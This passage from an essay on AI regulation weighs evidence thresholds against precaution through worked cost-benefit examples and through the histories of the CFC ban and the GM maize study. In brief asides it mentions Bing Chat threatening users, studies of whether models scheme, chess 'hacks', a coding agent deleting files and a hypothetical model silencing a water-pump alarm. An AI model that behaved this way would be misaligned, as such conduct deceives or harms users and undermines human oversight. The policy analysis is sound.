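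In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they took a more graduated position. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a measure needs stronger justification when it restricts people before a harm has materialised, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think a voluntary scheme for testing models before release needs comparatively little justification. Randall, from the precautionary side, also wants the required evidence to depend on the remedy, so the two camps differ here mainly over how much more evidence the stronger measures should require.

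### What a mistaken rule costs

Kapoor and Narayanan use history to support the premise that regulation is costly and hard to undo. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving the government a way to access all private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing an encryption program. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet.

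These cases show that a frightened government can propose bad rules, but they are weaker evidence that it cannot undo them. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the encryption controls, and Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, limiting it to people who knowingly helped a crime. The damage from a bad rule is mostly what people fail to build while it is in force, and this loss is real but very difficult to count.

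Kapoor and Narayanan make a better argument about escalation. To the extent that nuclear controls work, they work because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government determined to stop a dangerous capability from spreading would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They ask anyone who proposes the first restriction to say where they would stop.

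The evidence-threshold argument is a fair challenge to someone who wants to withhold a model, but it has little force against a duty to report incidents. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They also reject the worry that reporting duties inevitably lead to bans, arguing that a ban would follow only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that they needed one.

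Poor drafting is a more ordinary danger. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and another of the seventeen, counted 120 federal AI proposals in a single year and about 600 more in the states. Song considered them rushed and ad hoc, as Brice reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (2024). If legislators had to show strong evidence for each proposal, they would presumably pass fewer of them, but they would also drop some good ones.

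### Striking results without comparisons

The case for distrusting striking results draws on the ape-language research that Summerfield and colleagues use as a warning. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned more than a hundred signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers recorded such feats without working out how often chance would produce them. When Terrace examined a chimpanzee's entire output, he found a sixteen-sign string that consisted only of repeated requests for an orange. If someone had published just the first three signs, "give orange me", the chimpanzee would have seemed to produce a sentence.

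A similar selection can happen across a research field even when every team is honest. Suppose forty teams each test a harmless model, and each test has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a false alarm. There is an 87% chance that at least one team gets one. Newspapers will report that result and ignore the teams that found nothing. If a second team independently repeats the test, a false alarm has only a one-in-twenty chance of recurring, unless the two teams share a flaw in the test itself.

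Casado gives two examples of alarms that came to nothing. Many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have been in use for years and, in Casado's judgement, have had minimal effect on security threats. Many also feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, and Casado knows of no meaningful case in which they did. The examples are reasonable, but Casado chose them because they turned out well, which is the same kind of selection in reverse. A false alarm about a weak model in 2019 is also of little use in judging a warning about a much stronger one.

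Summerfield and colleagues, who are more careful, think the methods in the studies they reviewed are too loose to support strong claims "either way" about whether current models scheme. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Their criticism gives a legislator good reason to ask for the water team's records, but much less reason to wait for years.

### The size of the added risk

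Marginal risk matters because regulators have to compare it with the burden of a rule. In one version of the water example, the model added about 0.01 incidents a year, and in the other, where it attracted forty new attackers, it added about 0.38. If an incident does $2 million of damage, the added harm comes to roughly $20,000 a year in the first case and $750,000 in the second. A rule that prevented all of it for $200,000 a year would be worth its cost only in the second case.

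So the premise is correct for expensive rules. But a rule that cost $5,000 a year would be worth having in both cases, so the regulator could adopt it without knowing the exact size of the risk. The case for some measures does not depend on how much AI adds to the risk. In their 2025 article, Bommasani and colleagues recommend strengthening society's defences against dangers such as cyberattacks, where there is clear evidence of a serious problem even without AI. A second alarm at every waterworks is one such measure.

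Some marginal risks are also much easier to estimate than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes estimates that draw on case studies, incident reports and historical rates, with an expert reviewing every scenario. This is feasible for cyberattacks, which have a long history. Where there is little history, the estimate depends much more on the experts' opinions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about guesses applies to it too.

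A standard based on marginal risk can also be too lenient, because small increases add up from one model to the next (the "boiling frog" problem). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk that existing models already pose, eight releases can more than double it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that a company might count its competitors' expected future models as part of the baseline. Every company could then justify behaving recklessly by claiming that the others soon would.

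AI developers do not generally wait for this kind of estimate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they mostly use capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards if a model can do some specified thing. Established risk management in other industries starts from the likelihood and severity of harm. A government that insisted on a measured marginal risk before requiring any safeguard would therefore demand more evidence than many developers demand of themselves.

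### Whether the evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues argue that people who demand more evidence pay too little attention to where evidence comes from. Companies and researchers decide what to study and publish, so a policy based on whatever evidence happens to exist will systematically neglect some risks.

One reason is that companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that occasionally became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Companies may even prefer not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who report possible design faults by email, since the emails could later help the other side in court.

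Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Openly prejudiced statements in a model's output are fairly easy to find and to reduce through training. Subtler prejudice, in the ideas a model associates with different groups, often survives that training and gets less attention because it is harder to detect.

Casper and colleagues add that a record of success can hide a danger that has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, which contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. This example fits their argument less well than the others, because the engineers' mistake was to accept weak evidence of safety. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, so anyone who had insisted on properly quantifying the risk would have found nine launches far too few to be reassuring.

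The last source of bias is money. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Such ties may influence which questions researchers ask, though they do not make the research wrong.

Casper and colleagues then compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran against regulation. They print three uncomfortably similar quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and one from a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to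 think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

A high standard of evidence can be right even if bad actors abuse it. The tobacco history is also a poor example of what happens when regulators apply such a standard honestly. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe how tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to cast doubt on harms that researchers had already documented, and how fossil fuel companies misled the public although their own internal reports anticipated severe damage. Regulators who had seen all the evidence could have met a demanding threshold much sooner. They lacked access to the companies' files, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

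The history does show a practical weakness in the evidence-threshold view. If nobody states the threshold in advance, an industry can raise it whenever the evidence improves. "A high evidentiary standard" is vague enough to allow this. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, welcomed the 2024 statement's blueprint because it would commit people to a threshold beforehand. Transformer also suggested that those who call for evidence but refuse to name a threshold may simply want to prevent regulation.

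Casper and colleagues also criticize the statement for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors, Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, had ties to for-profit companies. Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the seventeen added a note acknowledging that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were expressing personal views, but the note still did not name the companies.

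The 2025 article discloses much more, including Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI. It also cites Casper and colleagues while conceding that people have misused evidence-based policy, sometimes to justify inaction. The dispute seems to have been less bitter than the charge suggests, since Casper and colleagues thank both Bommasani and Song for discussions. Policymakers should have known about these company ties from the start. Such an interest is a reason to examine an argument more closely, but it does not determine whether costly rules need strong evidence.

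Brice reports that Casado told an audience in December 2024 that "clearly I've got a bias" as a venture capitalist, and hoped academics and technologists would lead the discussion in future.

Biased evidence can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Hiscott, who mostly agrees with Casper and colleagues, notes that some AI executives, unlike tobacco executives, talk about the risks of their own products. A cynical explanation is that they want regulators to see them as the only people able to manage the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. So a regulator cannot correct for bias just by assuming that the risks are worse than they look.

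Bias toward exaggerating dangers is easier to discover, however, than bias toward concealing them. Critics can examine an exaggerated alarm once it is published, as Summerfield and colleagues showed, but outsiders may never know there was anything to look for if a company finds a danger and keeps quiet.

Even published claims that a model is safe are often impossible to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. Outsiders can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test because the code and data are public. When a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for setting the danger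 threshold where it did. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and third parties still could not reproduce the safety claims.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to ask developers for more evidence. Developers could show sensitive material to reviewers in confidence, and those who could not do even that would have to weaken their claims. The evidence-threshold view needs a similar rule for unreplicated assurances.

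### Whether evidence will arrive in time

The evidence-threshold argument assumes that adequate evidence will arrive in time. This is its weakest premise for a technology that changes as fast as AI, and the one its supporters defend least. Casado wants to wait until we have a "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk, but doesn't say when that might be.

Progress has been slow. In September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues called for research on marginal risk in every category of harm. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm an open model will do, because users can later retrain the model in ways that weaken its protections.

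Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Medicine has formal systems for grading evidence, but the equivalent for AI is at an early stage, as Bommasani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches US federal agencies through public comments, notes that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI. Researchers could therefore produce the evidence and still spend years arguing over whether it met the standard.

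Legislation adds to the delay, and Transformer warns that a law might take another 24 months after a dangerous capability appears. Summerfield and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would grow nearly elevenfold in 24 months, so legislators would be voting on evidence about models far weaker than the ones in use. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own estimate, public models trail the best ones by only a few months. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading therefore has a few months to act, which is not long enough for a careful study followed by a statute.

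Kapoor and Narayanan might answer that new technology changes society slowly, because organisations have to build products and reorganise their work around it. They apply this argument to AI's effects on jobs, where it is persuasive and governments will probably have time to observe what happens. But they accept that it does not apply to misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse they rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, which they would build up now without waiting for proof about any particular model. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had already recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They admit that the US federal government has done little about it.

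Evidence arrives in time for harms that are frequent and individually small. Fraud victims complain, and programmers post about the coding agent that deleted their files, so regulators can count cases and adjust the rules before the total harm becomes enormous. But as Transformer points out, ideally we would never have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe, because we could get it only by suffering one.

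Supporters of the evidence-threshold view can reply that they don't need a catastrophe as evidence, since tests can reveal a dangerous capability beforehand. The 2024 blueprint relies on this. But someone who accepts a capability test as sufficient no longer requires a measured rate of harm. They then have to decide how good the test must be, which is the same question that defenders of precaution discuss under the knowledge condition.

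Anyone who advises a legislator to wait should be able to say what evidence would be enough, who will produce it and by when. This is easy in the water town case, but nobody has offered a comparable timetable for evidence about a loss of control over an advanced AI system.

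## Acting now compared with waiting for a replication

People who would act now and people who would wait can use the same cost-benefit test and still disagree. Suppose a harm has a probability p of happening in the coming year and would cost society L. A rule costing C a year would cut the expected loss by a fraction e, either by making the harm less likely or by limiting the damage. The rule then saves e × p × L a year on average, so it is worth having when p exceeds C/(eL).

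The figures in this example are invented. Let L, the loss from an AI disaster, be $1 trillion, and let p be the chance of that disaster. A licensing rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes a fifth of the expected loss is worth having if p is above 1%, because 2/(0.2 × 1,000) is 0.01. A duty to report incidents that costs $20 million and removes a fiftieth of the expected loss is worth having if p is above 0.1%. An official who puts p at 2% should therefore want both rules, while one who puts it at 0.3% should want the reporting duty but oppose the licensing rule.

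A single demonstration can change an official's estimate of p, but it rarely provides evidence about e. If the licence removed a fiftieth of the loss instead of a fifth, its threshold would rise to 10%.

The threshold also falls as the imagined disaster gets worse. If L were a thousand times larger, a probability of only 0.001% would justify the licence, so anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could justify almost any rule. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) recommends that US agencies calculate the costs and benefits of rules against catastrophes, but warns them not to rely on the numbers alone when a tiny probability of an enormous loss drives the result. It says they should also explain in words why the danger deserves attention.

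### Three months for a replication

A government that has only one demonstration can also wait for a replication. Suppose a replication takes three months and settles whether the finding is real, and that the probability it is real is 1/2. If it is real, the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 4% a year, and if it is not, there is no danger. The overall chance is therefore 2% a year, twice the licence's threshold, so the licence is better than no rule.

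Over the three months of waiting, the average chance of disaster is 0.5%, which makes an expected loss of $5 billion. The licence would reduce that loss by $1 billion and cost $0.5 billion over the same period. Acting now is therefore better by $0.5 billion, provided that the government can withdraw the licence immediately if the replication fails.

If the licence stays in force for a total of five years even after a failed replication, the country pays $2 billion a year for four and three-quarter unnecessary years, or $9.5 billion. The probability of this is 1/2, so the expected extra cost is $4.75 billion. In this case, waiting is better than acting now by $4.25 billion in expectation.

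Over five years, ignoring interest and treating each year's danger alike, the licence produces these net benefits:

| Choice | Finding is real | Finding is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Act now, stuck with the licence for five years | $30 billion | −$10 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait three months, then act only if the finding replicates | $28.5 billion | $0 | $14.25 billion |
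| Act now, withdraw at once if the replication fails | $30 billion | −$0.5 billion | $14.75 billion |

Each year that the licence stays in force after a failed replication costs $1 billion on average, and the head start from acting first is worth $0.5 billion. Acting first is therefore worthwhile only if the government can withdraw the licence within six months of the failure. The two camps would disagree much less if they could agree on an expiry date and trust each other to keep it. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was a real case of acting first and withdrawing later.

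A slow repeal matters much less for the reporting duty. Adopting the duty three months early prevents $100 million of expected loss and costs $5 million. Even if it stayed in force for five years after a false alarm, the expected waste would be $47.5 million, so the government should adopt it without waiting.

### What a replication is worth

Economists define the value of information as how much a decision improves, on average, when people learn something before making it. A government that had to choose today for the next five years would adopt the licence and expect a net benefit of $10 billion. If it could first learn today whether the finding was real, the expected net benefit would rise to $15 billion, because it would avoid wasting $10 billion in the half of cases where the finding is false. The information is therefore worth $5 billion, and waiting three months for it would reduce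 that gain by $0.75 billion.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a business should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime.

Information is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. Suppose that the replication, until now treated as infallible, wrongly confirms 5% of false findings and misses 40% of real ones. If it fails, there is still about a 30% chance that the finding is real, and so about a 1.2% chance of disaster in the coming year, which is above the licence's threshold of 1%. The government would be right to keep the licence even then, so it has no reason to wait for the result. With the other numbers unchanged, a replication is useful for deciding on the licence only if it misses fewer than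 about 32% of real findings.

Small replications can easily miss rare failures. If a model silences a town's water pump alarm in 3% of attempts, a second team that tries 20 times has a 54% chance of missing it. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes the same weakness in studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers who gave each dose to 50 rats could not have detected a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Sampling a language model another 80 times is much cheaper, if the second team can get access to it.

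Even a good replication would not help decide whether to impose the reporting duty. If a replication that misses only 5% of real findings failed to reproduce the result, the chance of disaster would still be 0.2%, twice what is needed to justify the duty.

In practice, nobody knows the 4%. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes official US guidance, in effect until 2023, that allowed agencies to defer a decision when they lacked data but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that agencies will probably be unable to calculate those costs, because doing so requires the information they are waiting for. An official who decides to wait three months has therefore guessed, explicitly or not, at the hazard during those months.

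### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) used the development of wild land to argue for reversible options. A government that preserves a valley can build on it later, but once it builds, it cannot restore the valley if the land turns out to have been worth more untouched. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

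Both sides can use this result, because each can point to an irreversible step. For advocates of precaution, that step is the release of a model's weights, while for advocates of an evidence threshold it is regulation, because companies cannot recover what they spend on complying and legislators may never repeal the rules.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines both kinds of irreversibility in one example. A $2 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, the damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends adopting the policy immediately, because its expected benefits exceed its cost by $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is a 50% chance that the damage will turn out to be $10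 per ton and the policy won't be worth its cost.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the harm is harder to undo, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the pollutant breaks down at the original rate but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it, acting now is worth $98 million more. Pindyck adds that firms that think the policy might be reversed would delay some of their spending, which makes more of the cost recoverable. That would help an AI regulator who wants to act before a replication, but a company that delays installing safeguards is also less safe in the meantime.

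Pindyck finds that the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million if the possible damage is $0 or $40 per ton, with the same average as before. It rises because society would regret the policy more if the pollutant proved harmless. The worse outcome makes no difference, since society would adopt the policy in that case anyway. Someone who opposes early AI regulation could cite this result, but it depends on the average staying the same and on the policy still working ten years later. A newly discovered way for AI to cause a catastrophe usually raises the average damage, and the policy may be useless by the time anyone adopts it.

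Suppose the developer in the AI example will publish its model's weights next month, and the licence will have no effect after that. Waiting three months for the replication would then produce no benefit. Acting first would produce an average benefit of $10 billion, even if the government then has to keep the licence for five years. So lock-in was a good reason to wait when the danger could be dealt with later, but it isn't when the developer is about to do something irreversible.

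In economic theory, uncertainty can favour either early action or waiting, depending on the circumstances. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a pollutant never goes away. If all the costs of reducing emissions can be recovered, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some cannot, uncertainty can justify either more or less pollution at the start. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds in a climate example that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

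Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone builds. A replication fits this assumption as long as the rule still lets researchers use the model. A ban that also covered the researchers attempting the replication would prevent the test that could lead regulators to lift it.

Much of what people know about AI, however, comes from building and using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish this "learning by doing" from learning by waiting, in which time passes while the technology stays at the same scale. In their model, a company that doesn't bear all of the harm, or that captures an outsized share of the gains, chooses how fast to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This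 limit caps how far the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in. The regulator has no reason to object if the company goes slower than the cap, because a company that cares too little about the harm would hold back only for a good reason, such as bad news it had seen or expected.

Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never want to replace later. This is attractive if the worry is that a rule will outlast the evidence for it. But the theorem doesn't provide a level for the cap or a way to check that a company is obeying it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

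### Proof and the cost of error

The 1% threshold for the licence is a standard of proof, and it follows from the cost of each mistake. If the government adopts the licence and no disaster was coming, it wastes $2 billion. If it rejects the licence and a disaster was coming, it loses the $200 billion the licence would have saved, minus the licence's $2 billion cost, or $198 billion. The second mistake is 99 times as expensive as the first, so the government should adopt the licence if the odds of disaster are at least 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Requiring that disaster be more likely than not makes sense only when the two mistakes cost the same.

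Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because no evidence proves a hypothesis for certain, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also cited a statistics textbook for the point that the usual cut-offs, such as 5%, have no special status.

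One reply is that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This only slightly weakens the reply, because a scientist can report a range and say how firm it is. An official can then apply one threshold to the licence and another to the reporting duty. If scientists built the threshold for a ban into their conclusions, an official deciding only whether to require incident reports would get the wrong advice.

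Douglas's stronger argument is that long before the final report, scientists make choices that officials never see. Three sets of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a 1978 dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. The last set, seven experts in 1990, had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. Pathologists who call every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, but calling them all malignant will raise some false alarms. AI researchers make similar choices, such as counting unexpected moves among the "hacks" in the chess study.

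The best remedy is to publish the borderline cases along with the totals. A legislator considering a ban could then count only the clear cases of misconduct, while one considering a reporting duty could reasonably count the borderline ones too.

### When nobody can defend a probability

John Maynard Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" how likely some future events are, such as a European war. Many people think the same is true of a catastrophe caused by AI.

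Sometimes a rough range is enough. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which means checking whether a rule would pass at every point in the range. A rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth having, even if nobody can say which figure is likelier. In the AI example, suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of disaster is between 0.2% and 5%. The reporting duty passes across the whole range, so their disagreement doesn't affect whether to adopt it. The licence passes at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so breakeven analysis can't settle whether to require it.

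Treating every probability of disaster as equally likely doesn't help. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and if the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the average would be 50%, which would justify nearly any rule.

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it needs no probabilities. Gardiner, who defends it under the narrow conditions described earlier, imagines a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either get $100 or are shot. In the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is plainly more sensible, because you give up at most $100 to be sure of not being shot.

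Few AI rules would avoid disaster so completely. If the licence limits the damage from a disaster by a fifth, the worst outcome with it is a loss of $802 billion, including the $2 billion cost of the licence, compared with $1 trillion without it. Maximin therefore favours the licence. But if the licence makes the disaster a fifth less likely without limiting the damage, the worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion plus the cost of the licence. Maximin would then favour having no licence, even if the licence cost only a dollar. Testing before release mostly works by making disasters less likely, so maximin supports the case for precaution less than its advocates might expect.

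Sunstein objects that avoiding the worst case may be very expensive, sacrifice enormous benefits, or create new dangers that are just as hard to estimate. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in some cases, for example when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. But if officials know that a disaster is not improbable, they know something about its probability, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well justify preventing it.

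Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers cannot avoid using probabilities. People who say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still go to work, so they must think the chance is negligible. By the same reasoning, a government that rejects the reporting duty is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.1%, and it should have to say why. This argument usefully exposes a hidden assumption, but it doesn't supply evidence for it. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked who would dream of acting on it.

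Evidence for a probability can come from sources other than past disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* mentions that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Those predictions rested on physics and chemistry, but there is no comparably reliable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave.

### Unequal losses, lobbying and missing replications

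The arithmetic counts a dollar lost the same whoever loses it. Douglas points out that industry bears the cost of unnecessary regulation, while insufficient regulation harms the public's health. Suppose the developer pays the whole $2 billion for the licence but would bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. The licence is then worth having for the developer only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. The developer could accept every fact in the example and still oppose a licence that would benefit the country. People who would pay nothing towards the licence have the opposite bias, because they would gain from it however unlikely the disaster was.

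Lobbying can change numbers that the example treats as fixed. Companies that dislike the licence will press for its repeal, but a company that has paid to comply may want to keep it, since new competitors would have to pay too. Interested parties can also commission evidence. The paper industry requested the 1990 reading of the dioxin slides, and Maine relaxed its rules as a result. The new reading may have been more accurate, since pathologists had revised their categories in the 1980s. Still, if a licence depends on one replication, the developer has a strong reason to influence who carries it out and what counts as a failure.

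The replication may also never happen, because the second team might not get access or funding. If the government would never act without a result, waiting is worth $14.25 billion multiplied by the chance that the replication takes place. Acting now is worth $10 billion, even if the licence stays for five years whatever happens. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a replication is above about 70%.

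A deadline greatly strengthens the case for waiting. If the government commits to adopting the licence after three months unless a replication has failed by then, the lack of a replication delays protection by only three months. Waiting is then better than acting now and being unable to withdraw the licence later, whenever the chance of a replication is above about 11%.

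## Unreplicated findings in other areas of regulation

Officials in other fields have had to decide what to do about findings that nobody had repeated or measured, and later research has sometimes shown who was right. A decision can turn out well by luck, so it is fairer to judge officials by what they knew at the time.

### Ozone and spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used as coolants and to propel sprays such as deodorant. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland predicted from chemical calculations that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from much of that light. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* notes that there was still no experimental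 sign of ozone loss when the first countries banned most CFC sprays.

The US government waited at first. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that in June 1975 a federal task force put off a decision until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected an environmental group's request for action because it thought the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the Academy supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. The magazine *Resources* reported that the CPSC granted the environmental group's petition in November and that most European countries and Japan were being more cautious.

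The United States waited for an independent committee to check the chemistry behind the finding, then acted before anyone had observed the harm.

The ban was fairly cheap. CPSC expected it to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers sold in the United States each year, and most of the others already used different propellants. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists exemptions for some inhaled medicines and for aircraft maintenance. Shops could sell their remaining stock, and the agencies left coolants for a later decision.

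In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but they had not predicted the hole because their calculations left out the reactions on icy polar clouds that cause it. Estimates of the damage had been less reliable. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. An official who had waited for a better estimate would have received the lowest one a year before the hole was reported.

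The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The Saint Louis Science Center (2021) reports that 197 countries now outlaw CFCs and that the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The aerosol ban would have been sensible even if the theory had proved wrong. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so any damage from delay would have been hard to undo, while a deodorant maker could always have gone back to the old propellant. The ban supports a version of the precautionary view in which outsiders check the mechanism before regulators act.

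### Genetically modified maize

On 19 September 2012 a team led by the French molecular biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats developed tumours and died early after eating NK603, a genetically modified maize, or drinking water containing Roundup, the weedkiller that the maize tolerates. Nobody had repeated the study, which lasted two years rather than the 90 days usual in manufacturers' feeding studies.

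The team used 200 rats, divided by sex into groups of ten. For each sex, nine groups received some combination of maize and weedkiller and were compared with a single control group. Among the females, two of the ten control rats died early, compared with seven of ten in the worst-affected group. If diet made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear between two groups of ten about 7% of the time, and there were nine treated groups of each sex to compare with the controls. Rats of this strain also often develop tumours in old age whatever they eat. International test guidelines call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group in a cancer study.

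The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a first review within about two weeks and found the study inadequate for assessing risk. Its fuller verdict was that the data did not support the study's conclusions (EFSA, *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*). The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reported that the publisher found no evidence of fraud but considered the animals too few and of an unsuitable type. Séralini's team rejected this, writing "We maintain our conclusions" in a reply included in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013). Another journal republished the paper in 2014.

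Governments had reacted much faster than the journal. AgFunderNews' *Controversial GMO Rat Study Retracted After Severe Criticism* quotes a summary from *The Economist* that says Russia suspended imports of NK603 maize, Kenya banned all genetically modified crops, and France's prime minister said his government would press for a Europe-wide ban on the maize if the results were confirmed.

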